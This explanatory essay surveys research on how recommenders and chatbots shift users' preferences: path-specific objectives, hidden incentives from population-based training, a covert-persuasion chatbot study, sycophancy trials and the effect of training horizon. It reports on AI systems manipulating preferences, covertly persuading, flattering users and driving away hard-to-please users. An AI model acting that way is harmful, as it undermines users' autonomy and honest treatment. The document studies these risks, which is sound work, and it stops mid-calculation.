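In the model, the user never tires of repetition. In *Discovery Dynamics*, Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022) studied 125,000 users of a music streaming service who had each encountered at least one track from a new album forty times within two months. The chance that they played a track for at least thirty seconds rose at first, peaked at about the twelfth exposure, and then fell. For classic rock albums, which most listeners already knew, the chance fell from the start. People who encounter a new song forty times in two months are mostly fans, so others may tire sooner.

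A feed can show twenty different articles on one topic, so a study of comics from the same series is a closer comparison than repeated plays of one song. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had people rate fifty comics from five series on a nine-point scale. One group saw the series in rotation, and the other saw ten comics from one series before moving on to the next. Both groups read the same comics, so if preferences were fixed, the average ratings should have been about the same. They differed for three of the five series, by up to 0.57 points, although the study took less than half an hour.

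People who seldom read comics gave ratings 0.55 to 1.48 points higher when the series rotated, while daily readers gave ratings 0.39 to 0.69 points higher when the series came in blocks. The groups had only 16 to 23 people each, and the study doesn't establish why their preferences differed. But it suggests that the same run of headlines could bore one user and interest another.

When researchers collect ratings may also matter. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* notes that studies of mere exposure usually collect ratings after the repetitions end, while studies that find fatigue collect a judgment each time. A feed is closer to the fatigue studies because it records a response at every showing.

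Boredom would change the result in case 2. Suppose a topic's click probability follows the original rule for twelve showings, then falls by 0.05 with each further one. *Addressing the Long-term Impact of ML Decisions via Policy Regret* (2021) calls options whose rewards rise and then fall *single-peaked*. The myopic policy shows A for nineteen sessions, until its click probability drops below B's 0.50, and then shows B once. The planner shows A sixteen times and B four times, earning 13.42 expected clicks compared with the myopic policy's 13.35. The policies now behave differently, so an auditor could tell them apart from the logs.

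Boredom doesn't always make a myopic system and a planner choose differently, however. In *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2020), enjoyment of an option falls with repetition and recovers during a break. If this happens in the same predictable way for every option, choosing whichever is most enjoyable now is also the best long-term plan, so the two systems would make the same choices, as they do in case 2.

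The model also leaves out forgetting. Suppose the user's taste for a topic loses a tenth of its accumulated gain in each session when the feed doesn't show it. In case 2, the even split would then raise A to only 0.696 and B to 0.685. If the feed showed A every time, her taste for A would still reach 0.857, because she would have no chance to forget. If the feed then stopped showing A, she would lose about half of the increase after seven sessions.

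## Stability: when removing the incentive is enough

In the twenty-session example, the myopic feed had no incentive to change the user's tastes, but it could still leave them as lopsided as the planner did. Removing the incentive would have been enough if her tastes had barely responded to the headlines, or if the changes had done her no harm. The safety case for per-episode training depends on this condition, which *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* calls *stability*.

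### Delicate but stable

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call a part of the world *delicate* if it is both manipulable and *subtle*, meaning that it is hard to write a reward for. A company may have no defensible ranking of its users' political views, for example, or may think it wrong to impose one. Sometimes the ranking is clear but the designer can't use it, because rewarding a trading program for pushing up a share price, for instance, might be illegal market manipulation. If the delicate part is the code that calculates the reward, a system that rewrites the code can also remove any penalty for doing so.

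A part of the world is *manipulable* if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. Influence is deliberate here if the system has an incentive to exert it. A part of the world is *stable* if side effects are unlikely to do harm.

A puzzle box is both manipulable and stable. It opens when someone presses the right spots, but stays shut if they fumble with it or even use it as a mallet. Suppose the box has ten panels and opens after the right sequence of five presses. A random sequence of five presses has a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening it, but anyone who knows the right sequence can open it every time.

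The more the box is handled, the more likely it is to open by accident. After 100,000 random attempts, the chance that it has opened is about 63%. A system with no incentive to open the box may also press panels non-randomly. A feed trained on single clicks keeps pressing the panels that get clicks, and these may be the ones that open the box. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user for whom the most interesting content happens to be radicalizing.

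They also compare stability with the difference between safety and security in computing. Before deleting a code repository, a user may have to type "Delete my_repo". This makes the system safer, because hardly anyone types that by accident, but no more secure, because an intruder can type it too. A secret password would protect against both accidents and intruders. Removing a system's incentive is like keeping intruders out, so it works best where accidents are already unlikely.

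### Scoring an action as if preferences had followed a baseline

The frozen user model from earlier sections is one version of a more general method, the *path-specific objective*. For a feed that plans several sessions ahead, it works as follows:

1. The company chooses a default, such as showing random headlines.
2. It predicts how the reader's tastes would develop under the default.
3. For each headline the feed could show today, it predicts the rewards that would follow if her tastes still developed as in step 2. Everything else, such as whether she renews her subscription, can respond to the headline.
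4. The feed shows the headline with the highest total.

When the default is the baseline policy, the total in step 4 corresponds to J(π, Θ_b), which the definition of an incentivized shift subtracts from J(π). The feed therefore can't raise its score by changing her tastes, although they may still change, as with the frozen model.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, next to a river. The agent can take the long way, try the short way, or knock the person into the water.

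| | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| **Long way** | Reward of 1, and the trip ends | Reward of 1, and the trip ends |
| **Short way** | Nothing happens | Reward of 10, and the trip ends |
| **Barge** | The person falls into the river, with no reward | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, for a total of 10. The path-specific agent calculates its score as if the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does. By that calculation barging gains nothing, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1. In this example the designer could have added a penalty for barging, but the method is meant for cases in which nobody knows how to write the penalty.

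The researchers then gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. Occasionally it knocked the person into the river by accident, then deliberately took the short way and collected the 10 points. The researchers consider this responsiveness desirable in many cases, because the agent adapts to changes in its surroundings without trying to cause them.

For a feed, the same responsiveness allows side effects to build up. If the company measures the reader's tastes before each choice and scores the whole plan as if they won't change, the feed shows whatever she likes most at the moment. The myopic policy does exactly this in the twenty-session example, so her tastes change just as much as they did under per-episode training. Scoring the plan by her original tastes instead avoids this feedback but can lock in those tastes, as it did with Bob.

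The method is also hard to apply to real people, because the company has to know how a reader's tastes would have developed under the default while the rest of her life responded to a different choice. No experiment can put the same reader through both histories. So although a simulation can calculate the score, experiments alone can't determine it, except for effects that take only one step.

Path-specific objectives are still useful for research because they separate preference shifts that depend on the incentive from those that don't. A researcher can train one system normally and another with a path-specific objective, then compare how much their users' preferences change. Any shift that remains under the path-specific objective is a side effect.

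### A simulated news service

Farquhar and colleagues made this comparison in a simulation of news recommendation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step:

1. The simulation draws a user, with more loyal types more likely to appear.
2. A small neural network predicts which article the user will click on and uses the prediction to choose the top article.
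3. The user clicks on an article according to their interests.
4. The loyalty of that type of user changes by 0.03 times their interest in the top article.
5. Their interest in the top article's topic rises by 0.003. The simulation then rescales their ten interests so that the squares add up to 1.

Because of the rescaling, interest in the other topics falls when interest in one rises. Suppose a type of user starts equally interested in all ten topics, so each interest is about 0.32. If the recommender always shows them the same topic, their interest in it reaches 0.9 after about 380 showings, while each of the other interests falls to about 0.15.

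The network learned only to predict the current click and got no credit for later ones, but users' interests still drifted. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, the outer loop from their unit tests, which replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate ones every ten steps. Accuracy improved faster, interests drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated.

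Greater accuracy may have caused some of this extra drift. An accurate recommender shows people their favorite topics more often, which strengthens those interests even if nothing rewards the change. Krueger and colleagues therefore also compared drift at equal levels of accuracy. Recommenders with population-based training caused more drift than ordinary ones above about 60% accuracy, and less drift below it. The researchers concluded that only fairly strong recommenders could respond to the incentive that the outer loop had revealed.

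Farquhar and colleagues ran the simulation for 2,000 steps with 100 different random seeds. They treated interests as delicate but not loyalty, on the grounds that a news service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. The incentive came from the outer loop, so they changed only the score used to select recommenders. The new score measured how well each recommender would have done if users' interests had followed a baseline. They tried three baselines:

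- Interests stay at their starting values.
- Interests develop as they would under a recommender that picks articles at random.
- Each type's favorite topic becomes slightly more popular with them at every step.

All three slowed the drift by a similar amount, the random recommender slightly more than the others, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. None stopped it, because users still became more interested in whatever they saw, and an accurate recommender still showed them the same topics often. Context swapping, the remedy that worked in the unit tests, reduced drift at first because it slowed learning. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and they ended up causing more drift.

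Even completely random recommendations caused some drift, but the update rule implies that they gradually even out a user's tastes, because they raise all the interests equally on average, while an accurate recommender makes the favorite topic more dominant. The researchers measured drift by *cosine distance*, which depends on the angle between the old and new interests and doesn't distinguish broadening from narrowing. With only two topics, for example, interests of 0.8 and 0.6 could even out to 0.71 each, a distance of 0.01, or narrow to 1 and 0, a distance of 0.2.

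The 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues compares short and long horizons more directly. Each user's taste is a direction on a circle, and most users start near 130°. The researchers made users' choices more predictable around 80° and 270°, so a recommender can get more engagement from users with those tastes.

When engagement is judged by users' initial tastes instead of their tastes at the time, the myopic recommender's total falls by 3.72 and the long-horizon recommender's falls by 7.57, from 7.49 to −0.08. The size of the drop indicates how much of a recommender's measured success depends on the change in tastes. By this measure, the myopic recommender had about half as much effect as the long-horizon one.

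### What a simulation with built-in drift can show

These simulations show that removing an incentive doesn't always prevent harmful-looking drift. They also let researchers vary the incentive while holding the users' psychology fixed, which is very hard to do on a real platform. A method that fails even in simulation, as context swapping did, needs more work before anyone relies on it.

We can't learn from these simulations whether real preferences are stable, because the programmers decided how the simulated users respond. Krueger and colleagues point out that drift happens in their environment "by construction". If the 0.003 in step 5 were zero, no recommender could change users' interests. Their comparison also gave similar results only when users started out fairly evenly spread across types and loyalty changed faster than interests.

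A small change to the rule for how preferences change can also make the same incentive-free recommender look dangerous or harmless. Suppose each showing adds 0.003 to a user's interest in a topic, but the user loses a fixed share of the accumulated gain at every step. The gain levels off at 0.003/0.01 = 0.3 if that share is 1%, but at 0.03 if it is 10%. Choosing between these rates requires evidence about real people.

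The simulations also don't show that the drift is harmful. Farquhar and colleagues could score the ice-cream agent with a penalty for barging, but they had no equivalent for the news readers. They write that, as designers, they don't really know what desirable behavior toward users' preferences would be.

### How stable are political opinions?

Farquhar and colleagues hypothesize that political beliefs may be relatively stable because most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions. If political preferences already withstand these competing pressures, accidental pressure from a recommender may not add much. More recent experiments allow a partial test of this hypothesis.

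For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a general-purpose chatbot. After four weeks of ordinary use, one group's chatbot received secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end of the study, one of those groups also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

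Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers also treated support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote. By that measure, hidden persuasion shifted about 1% of votes, too few to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation shifted 21%.

This roughly matches the pattern of the puzzle box. A sustained argument moved opinions easily, but brief remarks hidden in conversations about other things hardly moved them. These remarks were deliberate and always pushed the user in the same direction. If they have little effect, unplanned remarks on the same subject, which might push either way, should usually have less.

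Part of the explanation is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. But the estimated effect on people who received the argument was only 0.068. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings to raise the subject had over twice as many persuasive conversations as people with the fewest openings, but their opinions moved no further. The persuasive remarks were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument.

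A side effect needn't be so rare, however. A chatbot that always sounds certain, or always describes public spending as a cost, could influence its users in far more than 3.4% of conversations. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) examined seemingly neutral chatbots that emphasize a value such as fiscal conservatism, and concluded that this subtle framing can shape people's judgments about the US budget without misinformation or open partisanship. The researchers chose the frames, but a company could also introduce one by accident.

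The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describes a similar risk from writing tools. In one experiment, 1,506 people wrote about social media using biased AI suggestions. Five minutes of writing this way changed their beliefs by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30% noticed the bias. According to the report, evidence from everyday use is limited, and exposure to competing views may make persuasion harder outside the laboratory.

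Feeds influence people more continuously than occasional remarks do, and the best evidence on them comes from X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US users to the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, those who switched were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. The switch had no detectable effect on party identification or on *affective polarization*, the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one.

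This experiment is closer to a test of stability, because the researchers studied the algorithm X built rather than one instructed to persuade. The algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts from traditional media. If X ranked posts only by the engagement it expected from each one, the change in political views may well have been incidental. But the experiment doesn't show how X trained the feed or whether anyone at the company intended the change.

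Switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. The researchers attribute this to the algorithm having led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they still saw after it was off. Researchers who turned off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 also found no political effects. As Gauthier and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that the algorithms had never had any, because the participants had already used them. Any earlier effects could have persisted after the algorithms were turned off.

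Only about a quarter of the participants in the X study had been using the chronological feed, which wasn't the default, so the evidence of an effect comes from some 1,200 people who may not be typical. Still, the result suggests that stability depends on the kind of preference. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, says in its summary that opinions on current issues may shift more easily than deeper political identities, which may need much longer than a few weeks to change.

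In studies of political feelings, too, targeted changes to a feed had different effects from general ones. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in people's X feeds for ten days. These posts made up about a tenth of the content. One experiment cut exposure to them by 91% and another raised it by 23%, and these changes altered affective polarization. Gauthier and colleagues detected no such change from switching the whole algorithm on. It therefore seems that changing a feed can manipulate these feelings, but that X's ordinary ranking affects them less.

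A single session may have even less effect. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site that imitated YouTube. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarizing effect on attitudes. However, participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. That is about one episode for a recommender trained on sessions, while the concern about per-episode training is the effect of hundreds of episodes.

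Together, the experiments support a modest version of the hypothesis. Political identity appears fairly stable over several weeks, and hidden persuasion on one issue had little effect in ordinary chatbot use. Opinions on current events are less stable, at least among people new to an algorithmic feed. Political views may also be protected by competition between parties and newspapers for people's votes. Other preferences may lack this protection, since few people try to change a reader's interest in football or a lonely user's habit of talking to a chatbot every evening.

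### Why stability is hard to prove

A single example can show that a preference is unstable. If an ordinary feed, trained without any incentive to change its users, predictably makes some of them worse off, the preference is unstable for that feed and those users. Proving stability requires ruling out harm for every kind of ordinary behavior, every kind of user and every length of use.

No manipulable preference can pass a test of stability completely. If some sequence of headlines would radicalize a reader, a feed with no incentive to radicalize her could still show her that sequence by chance. Farquhar and colleagues therefore describe stability as a matter of degree that has to be assessed empirically. A company could at most show that its system is unlikely to produce the harmful sequences.

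Even a large trial can miss rare harms. Suppose a company follows 3,000 users and none of them is harmed. If the true rate of harm were 1 in 1,000, the trial would still have about a 5% chance of finding no cases, so it can't confidently rule out a rate just below 1 in 1,000. On a service with a billion users, such a rate would mean almost a million people harmed.

Average effects can also hide large changes in a few people. An average change of 0.034 standard deviations could mean that everyone's opinion moved very slightly, or that 2% of people moved by 1.7 standard deviations and nobody else moved. On the five-point scale used by Velez and colleagues, 1.7 standard deviations is more than two points. They looked for differences between groups of users, and most of those they found were too small to distinguish from chance. But vulnerable people may not belong to any group that researchers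 have thought to compare.

Slow changes are hard to detect for a different reason. If the effect of hidden persuasion kept growing by 0.034 every eight weeks, it would reach about 0.22 after a year. The weekly surveys showed no clear growth of this kind, but their estimates had standard errors of about 0.02, several times the change expected in a single week. A company would probably replace the system before a trial had run long enough to settle the question.

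The definition of stability is also hard to apply to delicate states. Stability means that side effects are unlikely to be bad, but designers struggle to say what counts as good or bad for a delicate state. For example, Gauthier and colleagues measured a conservative shift, which some people would welcome and others would regret. Designers could avoid this disagreement by showing that preferences hardly move at all, but that requirement is stricter than stability because it also rules out harmless changes, such as a reader discovering astronomy through her feed.

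## Which cumulative harms are prevented, left alone or made worse

A company that can't show its users' preferences are stable still has to decide how long its training episodes should be. Short episodes prevent some harms that build up over many sessions, make no difference to others, and make a few worse. Which of these happens depends on when the harmful behavior earns reward and when it loses reward.

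### Reward now and reward later

Compared with the best alternative, a behavior such as showing clickbait earns extra reward g in the current episode and leads to extra reward L in later ones. Either can be negative. Per-episode training favors the behavior if g is positive, while training on the whole period without discounting favors it if g + L is positive.

- If g is negative but g + L is positive, only the longer objective favors the behavior, so per-episode training prevents it. In the two-day example, showing football had a g of −0.05 and an L of 0.2.
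- If both are positive, both kinds of training favor the behavior, and shortening the episode leaves the harm alone. In case 2 of the twenty-session example, showing A instead of B had a g of 0.05 and an L of 0.39.
- If g is positive but g + L is negative, only per-episode training favors the behavior, so it makes the harm worse. In the two-click clickbait example, g was 0.2 and L was −0.35.

Companies rarely know L, but they can roughly judge whether a harm is prevented, left alone or made worse by asking three questions. Does causing the harm require giving up reward now to gain reward in a later episode? Does behavior that earns reward now also cause the harm? Would the harm reduce later reward?

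| Harm | Sacrifice now for a later gain? | Caused by what pays now? | Cost shows up in later reward? | Per-episode training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-session plans to make a user more predictable | Yes | No | No | Prevents it |
| Cultivating a taste because it will pay later | Yes | No | No | Prevents it |
| Driving away users who are hard to please | Yes | No | Not if the reward is an average per visit | Prevents it |
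| Narrowing tastes from repeated exposure | No | Yes | Sometimes | Usually leaves it alone |
| Growing reliance on an assistant | No | Yes | No, since reliant users return | Leaves it alone |
| Confidence inflated by agreement | No | Yes | Seldom | Leaves it alone |
| Loss of skill | No | Yes | Only if the user's unaided work counts | Leaves it alone |
| Convergence across many users | No | Sometimes | No, since each user's reward counts separately | Leaves it alone |
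| Loss of trust through clickbait | No | Yes | Yes | Makes it worse |

The answer "Prevents it" assumes that no outer loop brings the incentive back. The answers also assume that episodes last one session or less, because training can reward a plan that fits inside an episode.

### Plans that pay off later

Making a user more predictable usually lowers reward at first, as it did in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. Carroll and colleagues describe two ways a short horizon obstructs such influence. If the influence takes at least N steps, a system whose episodes are shorter than N can't complete it during training, so training never rewards it. If the influence fits within an episode, the episode may still end before the system makes up the lost reward, as in the two-step example with Bob.

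Neither obstacle matters if each step earns reward on its own. A feed trained on single clicks can lead a reader through twenty steps toward extreme content, as long as each step shows her the headline she is most likely to click at the time.

Driving away users who are hard to please is a less obvious strategy. It doesn't help if the objective is total clicks, because even a user who rarely clicks adds to the total. But it can raise the average number of clicks per visit. Suppose a feed has two users who each visit once a day, and one clicks on 60% of visits and the other on 20%, for an average of 0.4. If the feed shows the pickier user something she hates on the first day, she doesn't click and never returns. That day's average falls to 0.3, but all later visits come from the other user, so the average is back to 0.4 over two days and reaches 0.45 over three. An episode of three days therefore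 rewards driving her away, while an episode of one visit doesn't.

A company can undo this protection without changing the episode. If it picks the chatbot version with the highest average rating, it favors versions that drive away their harshest critics. Engineers can also base the reward partly on later behavior. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a short-video system that scores each recommendation by a weighted sum of watch time, likes, shares and other reactions. The engineers set the weights according to how each reaction relates to the time users later spend in the app. A video that gets fewer reactions can then earn more reward if they are the kind associated with heavier use later.

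### Narrowing and what the feed never shows

Narrowing through repeated exposure doesn't require such a plan, as case 2 showed. Human studies can help establish whether this kind of behavior has lasting effects. But the studies of narrowing, reliance, confidence and skill described here changed what people saw or how a chatbot behaved without changing the training objective, so they can't show how much of a harm comes from the length of the episode.

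The late-night experiment by Luo and colleagues shows that a small change in exposure can affect behavior for weeks. For about a week in spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ranked the celebrities' sleep reminders higher between 1 and 5 a.m. The platform stopped the boost for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed. The researchers followed 200,000 users, half of them in the treatment group. About 18% of that group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. The average user gets about 400 videos a day, so the campaign directly changed at most one recommendation in 400. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the treatment group.

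Over those eight weeks, games also made up a 3.9% larger share of their recommendations than of the control group's, and books made up a 2.4% smaller share. Users became more likely to watch what the feed recommended in almost every category.

The change in behavior lasted, but it isn't clear evidence of a lasting change in preferences, since the researchers attribute it mainly to better recommendations. They can't fully rule out that the reminders made people like the platform more in general, but viewing of live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't select, did not increase.

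If the researchers are right, some narrowing reduces engagement, and the company may never detect the loss from users' ordinary clicks. A longer horizon could reduce this kind of narrowing, because trying an unfamiliar topic now can lead to clicks later. A longer horizon wouldn't help in case 2, where the planner also showed only one topic.

Narrow exposure can also stop people from discovering their own tastes. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who is unsure what she likes and learns from the difference between how much she expected to enjoy something and how much she did. A provider can choose goods for which she expects no difference, and keep selling to her without teaching her anything. If a reader wrongly believes that astronomy is dull and her feed never includes any, she will keep believing it. Comparing her tastes before and after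 would show no change, even though she has missed something she would have enjoyed.

### Sycophantic advice over three weeks

People often prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, so flattery can be rewarded immediately. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) trusted a sycophantic model's competence and morals more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried three unlabeled versions of a chatbot and chose one to continue with. Of the participants, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, well above the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

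Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week randomized trial with 1,364 US adults to see what such advice does over time. One group used no chatbot, and the others had twelve conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one. The researchers chose topics in which the user had done or was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so that uncritical support could do harm.

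People still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. They were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions with the sycophantic version (5.51 compared with 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people. The researchers found no effect on intellectual humility and no difference between the versions' effects on emotional well-being. They say the well-being result is consistent with other recent longitudinal studies of similar length.

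The chatbot's history was reset after every conversation, so any effect that carried over from one session to the next had to do so through the user. Per-episode training ignores effects of this kind. In the trial, a shift in a stated preference appeared early and persisted through three weeks of use, which could mean that most of the shift comes quickly. The trial doesn't show whether the shift would last after people stopped using the chatbot, or grow over a year.

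The comparison may also show a larger difference than people would encounter in everyday use. All three versions were GPT-4o with different instructions, and a second pass removed any remaining validation from the neutral version's replies. An ordinary chatbot would probably have fallen between the sycophantic and neutral versions. Because the sycophancy came from instructions, the trial can't show whether training would have produced it.

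Lengthening the episode wouldn't necessarily discourage advice of this kind. Someone who takes a problem to a chatbot instead of a friend gives the company another conversation. If training rewards return visits, g and L are both positive, and the previously incidental shift becomes incentivized. The user's disappointment with friends lowers the reward only if it eventually leads them to use the chatbot less.

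### Agreement and confidence

A chatbot's agreement can make people more confident even if they reason sensibly from what they see. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains this with a chatbot that picks examples to fit the user's hypothesis instead of drawing them from the world.

Suppose a user is trying to work out a number rule, and she thinks it equally likely that the rule allows only even numbers or all whole numbers. The chatbot shows her three even numbers. If she assumes they are random examples of the true rule, each is twice as likely under the even-numbers rule. The odds in favor of that rule rise from 1 to 2³ = 8, and her confidence in it from 50% to 89%. But a chatbot that always picks examples to fit the even-numbers rule would have shown her even numbers whichever rule was true, so she has learned nothing about which one is. If the true rule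 allowed all whole numbers, three random examples would have included an odd number seven times out of eight and corrected her.

The paper tested this idea with a task in which people tried to discover a rule. Among 105 people who used a default GPT model, confidence rose by 5.4 points (0.24 standard deviations) over three rounds. The model had no special instructions to agree, unlike the one in the three-week trial. The experiment shows that beliefs changed during one task, but not that the change lasted or which stage of training made the model behave this way.

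The longer trial gives some reason to doubt that confidence keeps accumulating. Ibrahim and colleagues asked people how certain they felt after each conversation, and the answers stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. People who used the sycophantic version were more certain than those who used the challenging one, but not detectably more so than those who used the neutral one. Participants discussed a different problem in each of the twelve sessions, and certainty may not build up across problems the way it could if the AI kept confirming the same mistaken belief.

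### Help now, skill later

An assistant can earn a good rating for a complete answer even if the user would have learned more from a hint. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI help affects people's later unaided work, in three randomized experiments with 1,222 people. One group solved problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, and the other group solved them without it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave both groups the same three problems.

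| Task (people analyzed) | Solved after using AI | Solved without earlier AI | Difference in standard deviations | Skipped, AI and no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment (305) | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% and 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment (585) | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% and 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168) | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% and 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but someone in the AI group who didn't understand fractions could have avoided exclusion because the assistant solved the problems for them. In the second experiment, the researchers decided whom to exclude based on a test taken before the assistant was available. The difference in solved problems was smaller but still present, while the difference in skipping was too small to distinguish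 from chance.

How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. But people chose how to use the assistant, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people themselves. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, has the same problem. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked, but those who needed help may have been slower to begin with.

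Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after 10 to 15 minutes of work, so their results show a momentary loss of performance and persistence. They suggest that this loss could reinforce itself, because working alone feels harder to someone used to getting answers in seconds, which makes asking again more attractive. They also describe longer research, including a randomized study by Bastani and colleagues. High school students in that study who practiced mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, though a version designed as a tutor partly avoided the problem.

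The researchers blame assistants that optimize for short-term helpfulness. Their experiments show the effects that instant, complete answers can have, but they don't compare assistants trained over different horizons. A longer horizon would discourage such answers only if later reward depended on what the user could do alone. L would be negative for a tutor whose reward comes from the user's performance on an unaided exam. But an assistant rewarded for successful work done with its help loses no reward when a user forgets how to do the work, and that user may send it more requests.

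### Effects across many users

Some changes are hard to see in any one user. A standard measure of concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each item's share of total consumption. Suppose ten readers each read about a different topic. Every topic has a tenth of the total, and the index is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. A feed then introduces all of them to football, which becomes half of what each person reads. Everyone now reads about two topics instead of one, but the index has risen to

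0.5² + 10 × 0.05² = 0.275

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reviews research on this pattern, in which recommendations widen what individuals explore while concentrating demand overall. It reports that findings on diversity often conflict.

An objective that adds up each user's reward separately has no term for how similar users become, whether the episode lasts one click or a year. Changing the episode's length therefore does not directly reward or discourage similarity. Users may still become more alike if the same items earn the most reward from all of them.

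A large experiment at Netflix found the opposite. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, compared two groups of subscribers, about 8.6 million people in total, over 60 days in 2025. One group kept the old recommender, while the other received each improvement Netflix made. The improvements lowered the concentration index by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for viewing. People watched 1.2% more distinct titles. Viewing moved from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles, while the least popular titles hardly gained.

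The researchers, who all worked for Netflix, think that a recommender recommends hits when it has too little data to identify a better match, and that it needs to do this less often as it learns more from the data. If they are right, a more accurate recommender can make users less alike, even though its objective doesn't reward variety.

The experiment shows a change in what people watched, which isn't necessarily a change in what they like. Both groups had a sophisticated recommender, so the experiment can't show whether Netflix viewers are more alike than they would be without one. It also doesn't isolate the effect of episode length, because the company changed many parts of the system at once and the engagement signals it optimizes are proxies for long-term retention. Users watched a wider range of titles but relied slightly more on the recommender to find them, as the share of viewing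 sessions that started from a recommendation rose by 0.5%.

### Why YouTube tried longer horizons

If clickbait makes users trust a feed less and click less later, a longer episode includes that loss in the reward. Carroll and colleagues, citing a 2019 talk by the Google researcher Minmin Chen, write that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a live test of a longer horizon on YouTube. The existing recommender, which the paper calls myopic, ranked videos by predicted immediate engagement. The new version ranked them by predicted engagement over several days. It used the same network structure and user information, so the horizon was the main difference.

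Unlike the experiments on sycophancy and skill, this test varied the training objective. But it measured success by engagement, which couldn't show whether users' preferences had changed or whether users would have welcomed the change. The researchers expected users to benefit from having videos that lead to longer engagement ranked higher. That is plausible when the alternative is clickbait, but less so when the engagement comes from a habit the user would like to break.

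Google has also used return visits to measure long-term experience. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (2022), whose abstract appears on Google Research's *Minmin Chen* profile page, says that recommenders have been moving from short-term engagement toward long-term experience. It focuses on whether users return to the platform, though it acknowledges that researchers are still working out what a good long-term experience is. Return visits fall when clickbait drives people away, but they rise when people come to rely on the platform.

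A company may also describe an objective as long-term when it covers only a single session. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) evaluates long-term satisfaction by the discounted reward within a session. Such an objective can discourage showing a headline that makes the user leave after two minutes, but it doesn't account for a loss of trust that keeps her away the next week.

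### What a longer horizon adds

To avoid losing a user's trust, a system has to predict how its recommendations will change her behavior. *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Mazoure, Mineiro and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that estimates how a policy causes users' behavior to drift across sessions. The paper argues that optimizing clicks can make recommendations worse by the long-term measure a company cares about. But the system could also learn from these estimates that a recommendation will make a user easier to please, or more dependent on the service.

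Suppose clickbait earns 0.2 extra clicks now and loses 0.06 in each later session. Another headline loses 0.05 clicks now but builds a habit worth 0.02 extra clicks in each later session. Over H sessions, their advantages over an ordinary headline are

clickbait: 0.2 − 0.06(H − 1)

habit-forming headline: −0.05 + 0.02(H − 1)

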